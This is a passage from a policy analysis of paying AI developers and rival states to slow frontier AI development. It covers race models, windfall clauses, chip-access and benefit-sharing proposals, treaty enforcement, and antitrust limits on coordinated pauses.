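Neither paper gives a price in dollars. In both, a single regulator makes the decisions, so nobody disagrees about the danger, has to agree to the terms or cheats on them. Rivals matter only because they set a deadline.

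### Why it can be cheaper to pay everyone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three rival developers that each choose how much compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. A developer that is a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are tied.

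Gan then asks how much a further month of delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly chances of catastrophe, before a developer accepted it. If a common rule binds all three developers, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to make up for getting the money later. A developer in a race would need 8.3%, which is 33 times as much. That consists of the same 0.25% for waiting, 0.5% because the developer counts only its own third of the harm, and 7.5% because it fears losing the prize.

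Those parameters imply a price, although Gan does not calculate one. A developer that waits a month alone loses 2.75% of the expected value of its stake, or $27.5 billion if the stake is worth $1 trillion. Worse odds account for 2.5 percentage points of that loss. If all three developers wait together, the odds do not change and each loses only $2.5 billion. A payer could therefore buy a month from all three for $7.5 billion, just over a quarter of what it would cost to buy a month from one. Slowing all three would also reduce the risk more. When a single developer slows to the pace that would be best for the group, the other two slow down only a little, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A common rule would bring it down to 6%.

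These prices are for a risk optimist, who places no value on the lower danger. A developer that shared the 75% estimate would already gain about as much from the extra month as it lost, so it would need very little payment.

Paying three developers is less of a bargain if the danger is smaller. Gan does not observe how strongly arriving early affects the odds of winning, but sets this effect so that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the same procedure gives a weaker effect. The lone month then costs about $6 billion on a $1 trillion stake, so paying one developer is slightly cheaper than paying three, though it improves safety much less. In Gan's baseline, the reduction in danger that each developer demands rises from 5.0% with two developers to 10.6% with four.

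The model leaves out the customer income counted in the 90-day example, so a payer would have to add the two amounts. It also assumes that all three developers agree about the danger. The joint price stays low only if they can check on each other, because one that secretly restarted while the others waited would improve its own odds at their expense. The same reasoning applies to states. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance counts for more.

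### The security that money cannot replace

A state that falls behind may be unable to catch up, and cash does not help much with that. How soon a rival could overtake a state that pauses depends on the rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader. The follower gets fewer of these ideas as the gap closes, so it needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. The leading state could therefore pause for a few months without a deal, but a longer pause would put its lead at risk.

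If both states pause, neither falls behind, but each could restart in secret. Their stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a secret restart would succeed. In the example, the follower's catch-up time falls from twelve months at the start to less than six after two years. Preventing a breakout therefore takes more and more monitoring, and the agreement fails once the monitoring costs more than either side gains from cooperating. With Gan's numbers, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

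Although money cannot buy security directly, the payer could cover the cost of monitoring and pay a government that doubts the risk each month to stay in the agreement. Gan assumes that both countries benefit from the lower risk of catastrophe. A government that doubts the risk would see a smaller benefit and abandon the agreement sooner, and a regular payment could make up the difference. The calculation omits what a state gives away when it lets inspectors in, which military planners may care about more than the cost of the inspectors.

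### Paying with technology

Another weakness of cash is that the payer may stop sending it. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) study two states, one ahead of the other, that compete to build a decisive form of AI. In each period a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. Nobody knows how many discoveries the breakthrough will take, but once it happens, the winner gains and the loser suffers from then on.

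Suppose the leader pays the laggard in installments to do no research. As the leader's advantage grows, the laggard becomes less of a threat, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and would rather resume the race before that point. The leader foresees that too and would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so neither side signs. A single large payment does not help, because the laggard can take it and keep racing.

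Sharing technology can avoid the problem. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one that it has already tested. The gap between them stays the same, so the laggard could still rejoin the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for the research, and both face fewer accidents.

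According to *The IAEA Solution*, when the rewards of leading are high, rivals can make a deal to avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. In one of the paper's numerical cases, the gap has to be exactly two discoveries. A laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to try to win, and if it is three behind, the leader no longer worries about it and keeps its discoveries to itself. It is hard to say what "two discoveries" would mean for the United States and China.

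Stafford and Trager also find cases in which a cash deal works and sharing technology does not. A cash deal can hold when discoveries come slowly, because the leader then keeps paying for a long time. If a laggard can do research in secret and only an accident would expose it, the laggard sometimes gains by cheating, and the leader then won't share its technology. The deal survives if the breakthrough is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or damaging, because the laggard then doesn't gain from secret research. In a separate version of the model, the leader can hide its discoveries, and a fixed schedule of transfers sometimes works.

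The two states hold the same beliefs about how likely accidents are and how far away the breakthrough is. A laggard that expected few accidents would gain less from the deal and would presumably want more technology. But the more technology the leader hands over, the closer the laggard gets to racing again, so the leader has less room to raise its offer than it would with cash.

Some laggards do not need to be paid. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

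### Sharing the prize in advance

Companies could also, in effect, promise to pay each other after the race. Under a *windfall clause*, every developer pledges to give away much of any extremely large profits it makes from AI. Nobody pays today, but the pledge makes winning less valuable, which reduces the incentive to cut corners.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) works this out with a standard model of an AI race. Each firm has some capability and chooses how careful to be, but care slows it down. The fastest firm wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. The parameter *e* measures how much firms dislike losing to a rival, from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster). If every firm knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*,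 up to a maximum of 1. A winner with a small lead and a strong dislike of losing therefore takes little care.

If the lead is 0.2 and *e* is 0.8, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.25, so disaster has a 75% chance. If both firms pledge 90% of the prize to good causes, which each values at 80% of keeping the money, losing is much less bad because most of the prize goes to causes the loser supports. The effective rivalry falls from 0.8 to about 0.1, which is below the lead, so the winner can be completely safe. With the prize counted as 1, the likely winner's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.82 and the loser's from 0.05 to 0.74.

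Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from joining in a wide range of cases and join more often when the race is more dangerous. The clause, like a contract with several developers, can take effect only once everyone has signed.

The results assume that all the firms agree about the danger. In the example, a leader that sees no danger expects the full prize of 1 without the clause and 0.82 with it, so it refuses unless someone pays it at least 0.18 of the prize. Before anyone knows who is ahead, the same optimist would sign without being paid, because the clause insures it against losing. With an even chance of winning, its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.78. Risk optimists are therefore much cheaper to bring in early. Cheating is a bigger problem for the clause, because a company that has made enormous profits may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts that are supposed to collect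 the pledge. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't solve it.

### Rewards, penalties and fees

Payers who dislike rewarding reluctant companies may prefer to penalize them. Han, Pereira and colleagues compare rewards with penalties in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020). In their model, pairs of developers compete over many rounds, and each either follows safety precautions, which take money and time, or ignores them. An unsafe developer moves faster but risks a disaster that destroys its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy is doing better.

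If an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, developers choose safety on their own when the risk is above about 78%. When the risk is below about 33%, everyone is better off with the faster approach. In between, developers ignore precautions even though they would all be better off following them. A safe developer can respond by slowing an unsafe rival, for instance by refusing to share knowledge, or by helping another safe developer go faster. Either response also slows the developer that makes it.

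Han and colleagues find that penalties can make safety the winning strategy in the middle range of risk, but can also suppress useful innovation where the risk is low. In several scenarios, rewards encourage safety without that side effect. This supports payments over penalties for governments that are unsure how dangerous the technology is, as most are.

However, the reward in this model is speed. A government that wants safer products can reasonably help careful companies grow faster, but this reward would work against a payer that wants delay. Han and colleagues also assume that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, and that developers can see each other's conduct after each round. The model does not include secret violations or differing beliefs.

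A later paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), does include developers who sign a promise and break it. Developers in its model choose whether to commit to safety, and only those that commit and then cheat are penalized. In short races, this produces good outcomes at every level of risk. Honest risk takers can proceed when the risk is low, and careful developers learn whom to trust. A side payment could work similarly, with the recipient free to refuse but penalized if it takes the money and breaks the terms.

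Developers could also supply the money themselves. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a matchmaking body that pairs up developers to share computing power and data. (A Pigouvian tax charges an activity for the harm it does to others.) Cooperation makes both developers more valuable, but it also brings dangerous systems closer. The matchmaker therefore charges a fee equal to the added expected damage and spends it on alignment research. Participation is voluntary, and developers join if the fee is less than both their gain from cooperating and the cost of arranging a deal themselves.

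The fee is attractive because a company's decision to join does not depend on how dangerous it thinks AI is. A company that doubts the risk would think the fee pointless but pay it to get the deal. However, the fee could be far larger than the gain from the deal. Suppose two companies worth $200 billion each become 1% more valuable by cooperating, a gain of $4 billion in total. Assume also growth of 20% a year, two years of safety research before release and a safety learning rate of 0.3 a year, which all look plausible. Kapelko's formula then implies that the deal brings the release of their systems forward by about five weeks and makes a disaster 1.6 percentage points more likely. If a disaster costs $200 billion, the fee is $3.3 billion and the companies join. If the fee has to cover a loss to the world of $50 trillion, it is $823 billion, about 200 times the gain. A larger deal would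 not help, because the fee grows in proportion. So the fee can make developers pay for damage on the scale of their own companies, but probably not for the catastrophe that worries pessimists most.

Kapelko warns that more deals would make the AI race worse if much of the alignment research that the fees pay for also makes AI more capable. Kapelko relies on the threat of exclusion from future deals to stop developers from bypassing the matchmaker. That threat should work among a few companies that expect to deal with each other for years, but less well if one of them is about to win the race.

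### When no payment is needed

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms would slow down out of self-interest. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities, from stopping completely to going at full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that research. Each firm's profits rise with its own capabilities and fall with its rival's, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

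If running ahead of safety is only slightly dangerous, both firms race. If it is very dangerous, a race cannot last, because a firm does better by slowing down even against a rival that never does. Between these levels of danger, the firms may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. There they may need assurance about each other's plans more than they need money. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer builds a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

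In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know and agree on how dangerous it is to run ahead, but the formulas can also show what happens if they disagree. If the danger is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, and the profit, discount and safety-speed figures come from one of the paper's examples, pacing is worth 0.40 times each firm's current rate of profit. Racing is worth 0.345 at a danger level of 0.9 and 0.455 at a level of 0.2. If one firm believes in the higher level and its rival in the lower, the worried firm expects to gain about 0.055 from pacing, and the optimist expects to lose almost exactly as much. The worried firm could just afford to compensate its rival. The optimist might ask for more, since it would do even better by racing while the worried firm held back.

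*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who disagree about how much computing power it takes to make AI safe, and who know what the others think. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. An outside body can lower the price of computing power for one of them.

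This suggests that a pessimist could instead subsidize the developer that is already worried. Jensen and colleagues find that such a subsidy usually makes disaster less likely if that developer is much more worried than its competitors. If it is only somewhat more worried, the subsidy often makes disaster more likely, and a small one can intensify the race. A large enough subsidy to any single developer makes disaster as unlikely as the payer wishes, because the others can no longer compete and the favored one can spend freely on safety. That would also give one company the market, which a government may not want to do. The subsidy has no conditions, so the developer has no promise to break. No developer in this model can leave the race, so the model gives no estimate of what a risk optimist would charge to stop.

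## Proposals for paying states

Most published proposals for paying states offer AI or the chips that run it, rather than money. Most would also give these to countries far from building a frontier system. Those countries would probably ask for much less than a rival would, but their restraint would also reduce risk less.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a bargain among the United States, its democratic allies and most other states willing to accept the terms. Members would hold frontier AI at home to a common safety standard and share the benefits of safe systems with one another. They would also act together to stop non-members from building dangerous systems, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The title refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy while containing its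 dangers.

O'Keefe presents the sharing as compensation for the burden of the rules, which makes it a side payment. The states that gain most from AI would pay, mainly to members in the Global South. Recipients could choose among subsidized access to AI models, help adapting models to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running models, support for domestic expertise, and cash. O'Keefe does not suggest an amount.

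A country without frontier developers gives up little by promising to regulate them. Its contribution is mostly a promise not to become a refuge for companies escaping the rules elsewhere. O'Keefe thinks the offer to such a country would still have to be ambitious, partly because China may offer technological aid with fewer conditions. A country that has a Chinese offer will join Chips for Peace only if it would be better off than under that offer, even after accepting the rules, so competition between donors raises the minimum it will accept.

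The proposal offers less to China, the rival whose restraint matters most. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join. If it did, it would probably pay rather than be paid, given its position in AI. The arrangement also depends on its members being able to exclude other states. The United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain, but they would lose much of their leverage if China built its own chip industry.

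In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes using access to chips as the reward. Under the "Secure Chips Agreement", participating states would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that comply with an international agency's safety rules. Stockpiling these chips is hard because newer ones make them uncompetitive within years or even months, so exporters could punish a country that breaks the rules by refusing to sell it the next generation. This partly addresses one of O'Keefe's worries, that a state might collect computing power and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), then leave the agreement and keep them.

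Whether access to chips counts as a side payment depends on the access a country already has. A Gulf state that can already buy chips would lose that access by refusing, so the agreement works like a sanction. Belfield expects that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. For China, which faced strict American export controls when Belfield was writing, the same terms would be an improvement, because they offer a way to earn looser controls.

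That offer loses value if China can get the technology anyway, and Washington cannot trade access for restraint if it already allows that access for commercial reasons. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the administration's approach has led the United States to accept more commercial cooperation between American and Chinese AI providers.

### Sharing AI's benefits

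In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to share the benefits of AI internationally. A country can share the inputs to AI, such as computing power, data and talent; access to finished systems; or the proceeds, through cash transfers, shares in AI companies or a global development fund.

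Many people call for sharing AI for reasons other than securing safety limits. The United Nations' AI advisory body has argued for it as a means to development and self-determination, and officials in the Trump administration have wanted to spread American AI to counter the influence of rivals. Dennis and colleagues suggest that frontier states could make access conditional on compliance with safety protocols. A UN fund that gave poor countries AI without such a condition would be ordinary aid. But some recipients would call the condition coercion, which Dennis and colleagues count among the main obstacles to sharing.

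Sharing may also be redundant. Dennis and colleagues note that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama were already available in most countries. Nobody had to sign a safety agreement to use them, so a payer has to offer something the recipient cannot buy. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk options, such as paying for basic digital infrastructure. That is sensible development policy, but a frontier state would not slow its AI program in return.

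### Sharing benefits or sharing power

Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers the harder case of what the US government could offer a rival. It distinguishes *power-sharing*, which significantly changes the balance of power between giver and recipient, from *benefit-sharing*, which does not. Supervised use of an American model would be benefit-sharing, while handing over model weights, offensive military technology or a veto over important decisions about AI would be power-sharing. The line is blurry because a large enough irrevocable gift of money also shifts power.

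Justen suggests that the United States could reward countries for joining a coalition like O'Keefe's. It could also offer rivals something valuable, such as AI models for defensive uses, if they credibly promised to stop high-risk development and not to steal model weights. That would protect the American lead and let the United States slow down to do more safety work.

Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would persuade China to halt its most advanced work. China could fear that the United States would break the agreement and keep complete control of a powerful technology, leaving China with little in return for halting. If relations were bad enough, China might preemptively attack American data centers. A share of power would address China's fear by leaving it some means of protecting itself.

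China might ask for less. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful tool, not to achieve artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at all kinds of thinking). Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese research center, lists job losses, education and access to digital infrastructure among the concerns China and the United States share. If these accounts describe the government's priorities, Beijing might give up the most dangerous AI work in return for help with ordinary uses. But a government can think AI is safe and still expect it to decide the contest between great powers, and such a government would not accept strict limits in return for tools and money.

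### Five forms of payment

The table gives a rough comparison of five forms of payment.

| Form | Value to a risk optimist | Can the payer withdraw it? | Does it speed up the recipient's AI work? | Cost to the payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | High for a poorer state, low for a rival power | Only payments not yet made | Yes, if spent on AI | The full sum, in public view |
| Chips | High where export controls apply | Not after delivery, but they age quickly | Yes, more than any other form | Part of its technological lead |
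| Monitored model access | Moderate, lower if similar models are on sale | Yes, at any time | Somewhat | Fairly low, mostly computing capacity |
| Security guarantees | High for a threatened state that trusts the payer | Yes, by failing to honor them | Hardly | Small until a crisis, then possibly enormous |
| A say in decisions | High for a state that fears domination | Hard, if the recipient holds a technical control | Only if secrets come with it | Freedom to act alone |

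Restrictions on how a recipient may use its chips can be easy to get around. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 of them to run AI services and 40,000 to train new models. If a payer gives it 60,000 chips that can only run services, it can move all of its own chips to training, which increases its training chips from 40,000 to 100,000. The restriction therefore does little unless the payer also monitors the recipient's existing chips. Recipients may also pass technology on. Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that even partnerships with friendly countries could end up supplying the Chinese military.

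Model access is the easiest benefit to control. Justen lists many of the options. The provider could offer a narrow model for healthcare instead of a general one, withhold its newest models, filter the answers, or slow or cut off the service. But a general model that writes good code would also help the recipient's AI researchers. The provider would have to block that use, which might be the one a frontier state wanted most.

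The easier a benefit is to withdraw, the less it is worth to the recipient. Suppose model access is worth $100 billion a year for ten years, or $1 trillion in all. If the recipient sees a 20% chance each year that the payer will cut it off for good, the expected value falls to about $357 billion. To match a guaranteed offer, the payer would have to provide almost three times as much.

A government may not own the benefits it wants to share. Justen points out that most of the gains from AI may go to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, leaving the US government with little more than extra tax revenue. The government would then have to buy model access from these companies, or compel them to provide it, before it could offer any to China.

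### The payer's credibility problem

As in Stafford and Trager's model of an AI race, a recipient that slows down loses, over time, the leverage that secured the payment. In the earlier example of the invented states A and B, B's program would cost A an expected $1 trillion. Suppose A promises B $600 billion at the end of a two-year halt and keeps developing AI itself. By then B has lost researchers, its chips are old and A is far ahead. If a restart by B would now cost A only an expected $200 billion, A can expect to save $400 billion by breaking its promise. B can foresee this, so it should not sign.

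Justen expects the problem to get worse as AI improves. The leading state might gain new weapons, great wealth or a defense against nuclear attack, and could then break almost any agreement with few consequences. The belief that this could happen is enough to make other states refuse deals they would otherwise want. Justen offers several conventional remedies, including treaties that Congress ratifies and a record of kept promises, but thinks they may all fail at that stage.

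Paying everything in advance would put A at risk instead, because B could take the money and restart. If A pays $25 billion a month for 24 months, neither side can cheat the other out of more than about one month's payment. But B may still lose out, because the cost of falling behind can grow faster than the payments. If six months of restraint have already cost B $200 billion in lost position, A should have paid it $200 billion by then, even though that is a third of the total price and only a quarter of the 24 months have passed.

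A schedule like that compensates B for its financial losses if A stops paying, but it does not restore B's security or keep A paying once B is no longer a threat.

Escrow could make breaking the agreement more expensive. Justen suggests that each side could deposit something valuable with a neutral third party and lose it if it backed out. A would gain $400 billion by refusing to pay at the end, so its deposit would have to be worth more than that. Alternatively, A could hand over the whole $600 billion at the start, and the third party could release it to B as inspectors confirmed the halt.

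Either arrangement needs a custodian that neither A nor B can control, which may be impossible if A is about to become far more powerful than everyone else. Losing a deposit would also matter less to A if AI were making it rich. Escrow therefore seems most useful for short agreements that end well before anyone expects a decisive lead. Justen calls the idea speculative.

Justen also proposes that the two sides take small, reversible steps. China could at first halt its program without dismantling it, so it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. This would preserve some of China's leverage, but the United States would be buying less permanent restraint. The ability to restart would also lose value while American developers kept advancing. Reversible steps therefore work better if both countries pause.

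In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo goes further, arguing that if a US–China agreement collapses, the data centers built since it began should be destroyed. Otherwise, he argues, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Destroying them would bring both countries closer to where they started, although they would keep what their researchers had learned in the meantime.

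A state paid to accept limits is safer if it can enforce the deal itself. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a joint project with half of its data centers outside the United States. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches, and each member would hold part of the encrypted model weights. If the United States tried to exclude its partners, they could shut the system down.

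The same plan would leave the United States largely in control of the project, so partners would mainly gain a means of defense rather than an equal say. The US government would presumably be much less willing to give a kill switch to China than to an ally that shared the costs. Power-sharing is therefore the promise a payer would least like to make to a rival, even though it is the most convincing one available.

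### Plans that rely on penalties

The alternative to paying states is to penalize those that refuse limits. A coalition has to pay every state that accepts its offer, but it doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. Suppose ten countries could each build a dangerous system and each wants $280 billion to stop. Paying them all would cost $2.8 trillion, and the last to sign could demand even more. A coalition that controlled the chips needed to build these systems could threaten all ten countries at once, without encouraging others to ask for money.

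In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for including every country. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every kind of thinking). They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

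The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. It would also require any group of more than 16 top AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility.

The institute's draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, spells out the penalties. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. If sanctions and other measures failed, they could sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware of any state trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters. The others could still use force if it resumed the work after leaving.

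Both documents include small payments or benefits for members. Scher and colleagues write that security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could encourage countries to join. Under the draft treaty, chip sales between members would normally be approved, and members could make voluntary contributions to help one another use safe AI. The main reward is that members, unlike outsiders, would be allowed to keep large numbers of AI chips. The ozone treaty also restricted trade with outsiders, but its richer members paid the poorer ones to comply.

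Penalties work only once a coalition is strong enough to impose them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and hope that a better understanding of the danger will change this. Until then, no coalition could plausibly force either country to stop. Force is also riskier against a nuclear-armed outsider, which, unlike members, would not have promised to refrain from treating a justified attack as a provocation.

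AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the plan would work without trust between the two governments. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate about 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centers that both could audit. They would then raise the permitted level of AI capability together.

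Each country would also place data centers where the other could destroy them. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticizes the idea of putting Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, and argues that such vulnerability does not necessarily produce stability.

Plan A offers China no cash, but the United States would in effect give up its lead in AI, which China might value more. Astral Codex Ten argues that an enforced tie favors China because China is behind. The plan would also make AI companies publish their research, which Kokotajlo expects to help other companies and countries catch up. Scher and colleagues likewise list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their agreement.

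A risk optimist in Beijing could accept such a deal without believing that AI is dangerous. The deal therefore works as a large side payment, although neither plan relies on it as one. However, it appeals to an optimist only while China is behind. If China caught up before signing, a tie would give it nothing, and the United States would have to offer something else. The payment is also designed to speed up the recipient's AI work, so it is safe only while the limits on both countries hold.

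Other countries would accept Plan A's rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a nice gesture" that is not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI on its own. Friedman disagrees and expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and others to bargain over technology, exemptions, security guarantees and industrial profits.

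Friedman's objection is strong, and it also applies to the institute's plan. According to O'Keefe, Taiwan's TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Both companies would lose sales if their governments cut off outsiders, so a coalition that relies on denying chips may first have to pay the countries that supply them. For this reason, Justen suggests offering Taiwan and others more American protection and financial benefits.

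Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's creators put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, the United States could get some of China's restraint without paying for it.

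Some specialists on China would not exchange payment for restraint at all. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that agreeing to do the same things matters much less than the US and China both getting better at building AI safely, and recommends that they work in parallel and share information. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this approach as ruling out restraint that one side adopts only because the other does the same or makes a concession. Neither side has to trust a promise of payment, but a government that sees little danger would still do little because it has no reason to do more.

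## Paying companies: competition law, public buyouts and subsidies

Most frontier developers are private companies, so a rival developer or a government could also pay them directly. The law treats these two kinds of payer very differently.

### When a rival is the payer

Paying a competitor not to compete is one of the clearest violations of competition law. In 1980, two companies that sold bar exam preparation courses agreed that one would leave the state of Georgia to the other, in return for $100 per student and a share of revenue. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), the Supreme Court held the agreement illegal on its face.

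Drug companies have used a subtler version, in which the maker of a brand-name drug sues a generic manufacturer for infringing its patent, then settles by paying the manufacturer to stay off the market for some years. Lawyers call this a reverse payment because the company that sued pays the one it accused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the brand earns $500 million a year alone. If the generic enters the market, the brand earns $200 million, the generic earns $100 million, and customers save at least the other $200 million. Keeping the generic out is worth $300 million a year to the brand and costs the generic maker $100 million, so both gain from any payment between those amounts. This is a Coasean bargain in which the surplus comes from customers, who take no part in the talks.

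The leading case is *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years, and Actavis agreed not to sell its copy of Solvay's testosterone gel until 2015. The companies described the money as a fee for promoting the gel to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, wanted courts to presume such deals illegal. The Supreme Court declined, but ruled that the deals can break the law even while the patent is in force. Judges must weigh the harm and benefit of each deal under the "rule of reason". Justice Breyer's opinion for the Court treated a large, unexplained payment as a sign that the patent holder doubts its patent and is sharing monopoly profits with the challenger.

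An AI developer that paid a rival to wait would probably be in a worse position than Solvay, whose patent gave it some right to exclude competitors. Without a patent, the deal looks more like the bar-exam agreement. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) explains that even an unpaid agreement to pause is, in form, a deal among competitors to limit output, which courts ordinarily condemn without hearing any justification.

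If a court did hear such a case, it might not accept safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of competition law. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risk, but notes that a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages.

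The contract would make the competition case easier to prove. Felstead notes that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, also establish that an agreement exists. Payment would suggest a commercial motive, since a leading company profits when a rival pauses, and a judge could not tell from the payment whether the leader was worried about AI.

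Developers could reduce the legal risk by making weaker commitments to one another. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses, and others pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge in court, but rivals have little assurance that the others will pause. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between on both legal risk and assurance. OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that carrying out this promise might amount to an illegal agreement, since the other project would presumably have to consent.

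### The slowdown lawsuit and the request for a waiver

Subscribers have already sued over an alleged slowdown agreement that involved no payments. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies reached an agreement to slow down, largely on September 12 (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). That day, Amodei published his first pacing essay, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

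The companies can reply that publicly agreeing with an essay is different from making a deal. A signed contract with a price in it would remove that objection.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Even the waiver Amodei requested would probably not cover paying a company for restraint, which goes much further than a conversation.

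Officials reacted badly anyway. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption set off "all of my alarm bells" (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Some senators were more receptive, and at one point in 2026 they secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

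For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety benefits against lost competition, because supporters of other social goals would then demand the same treatment. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

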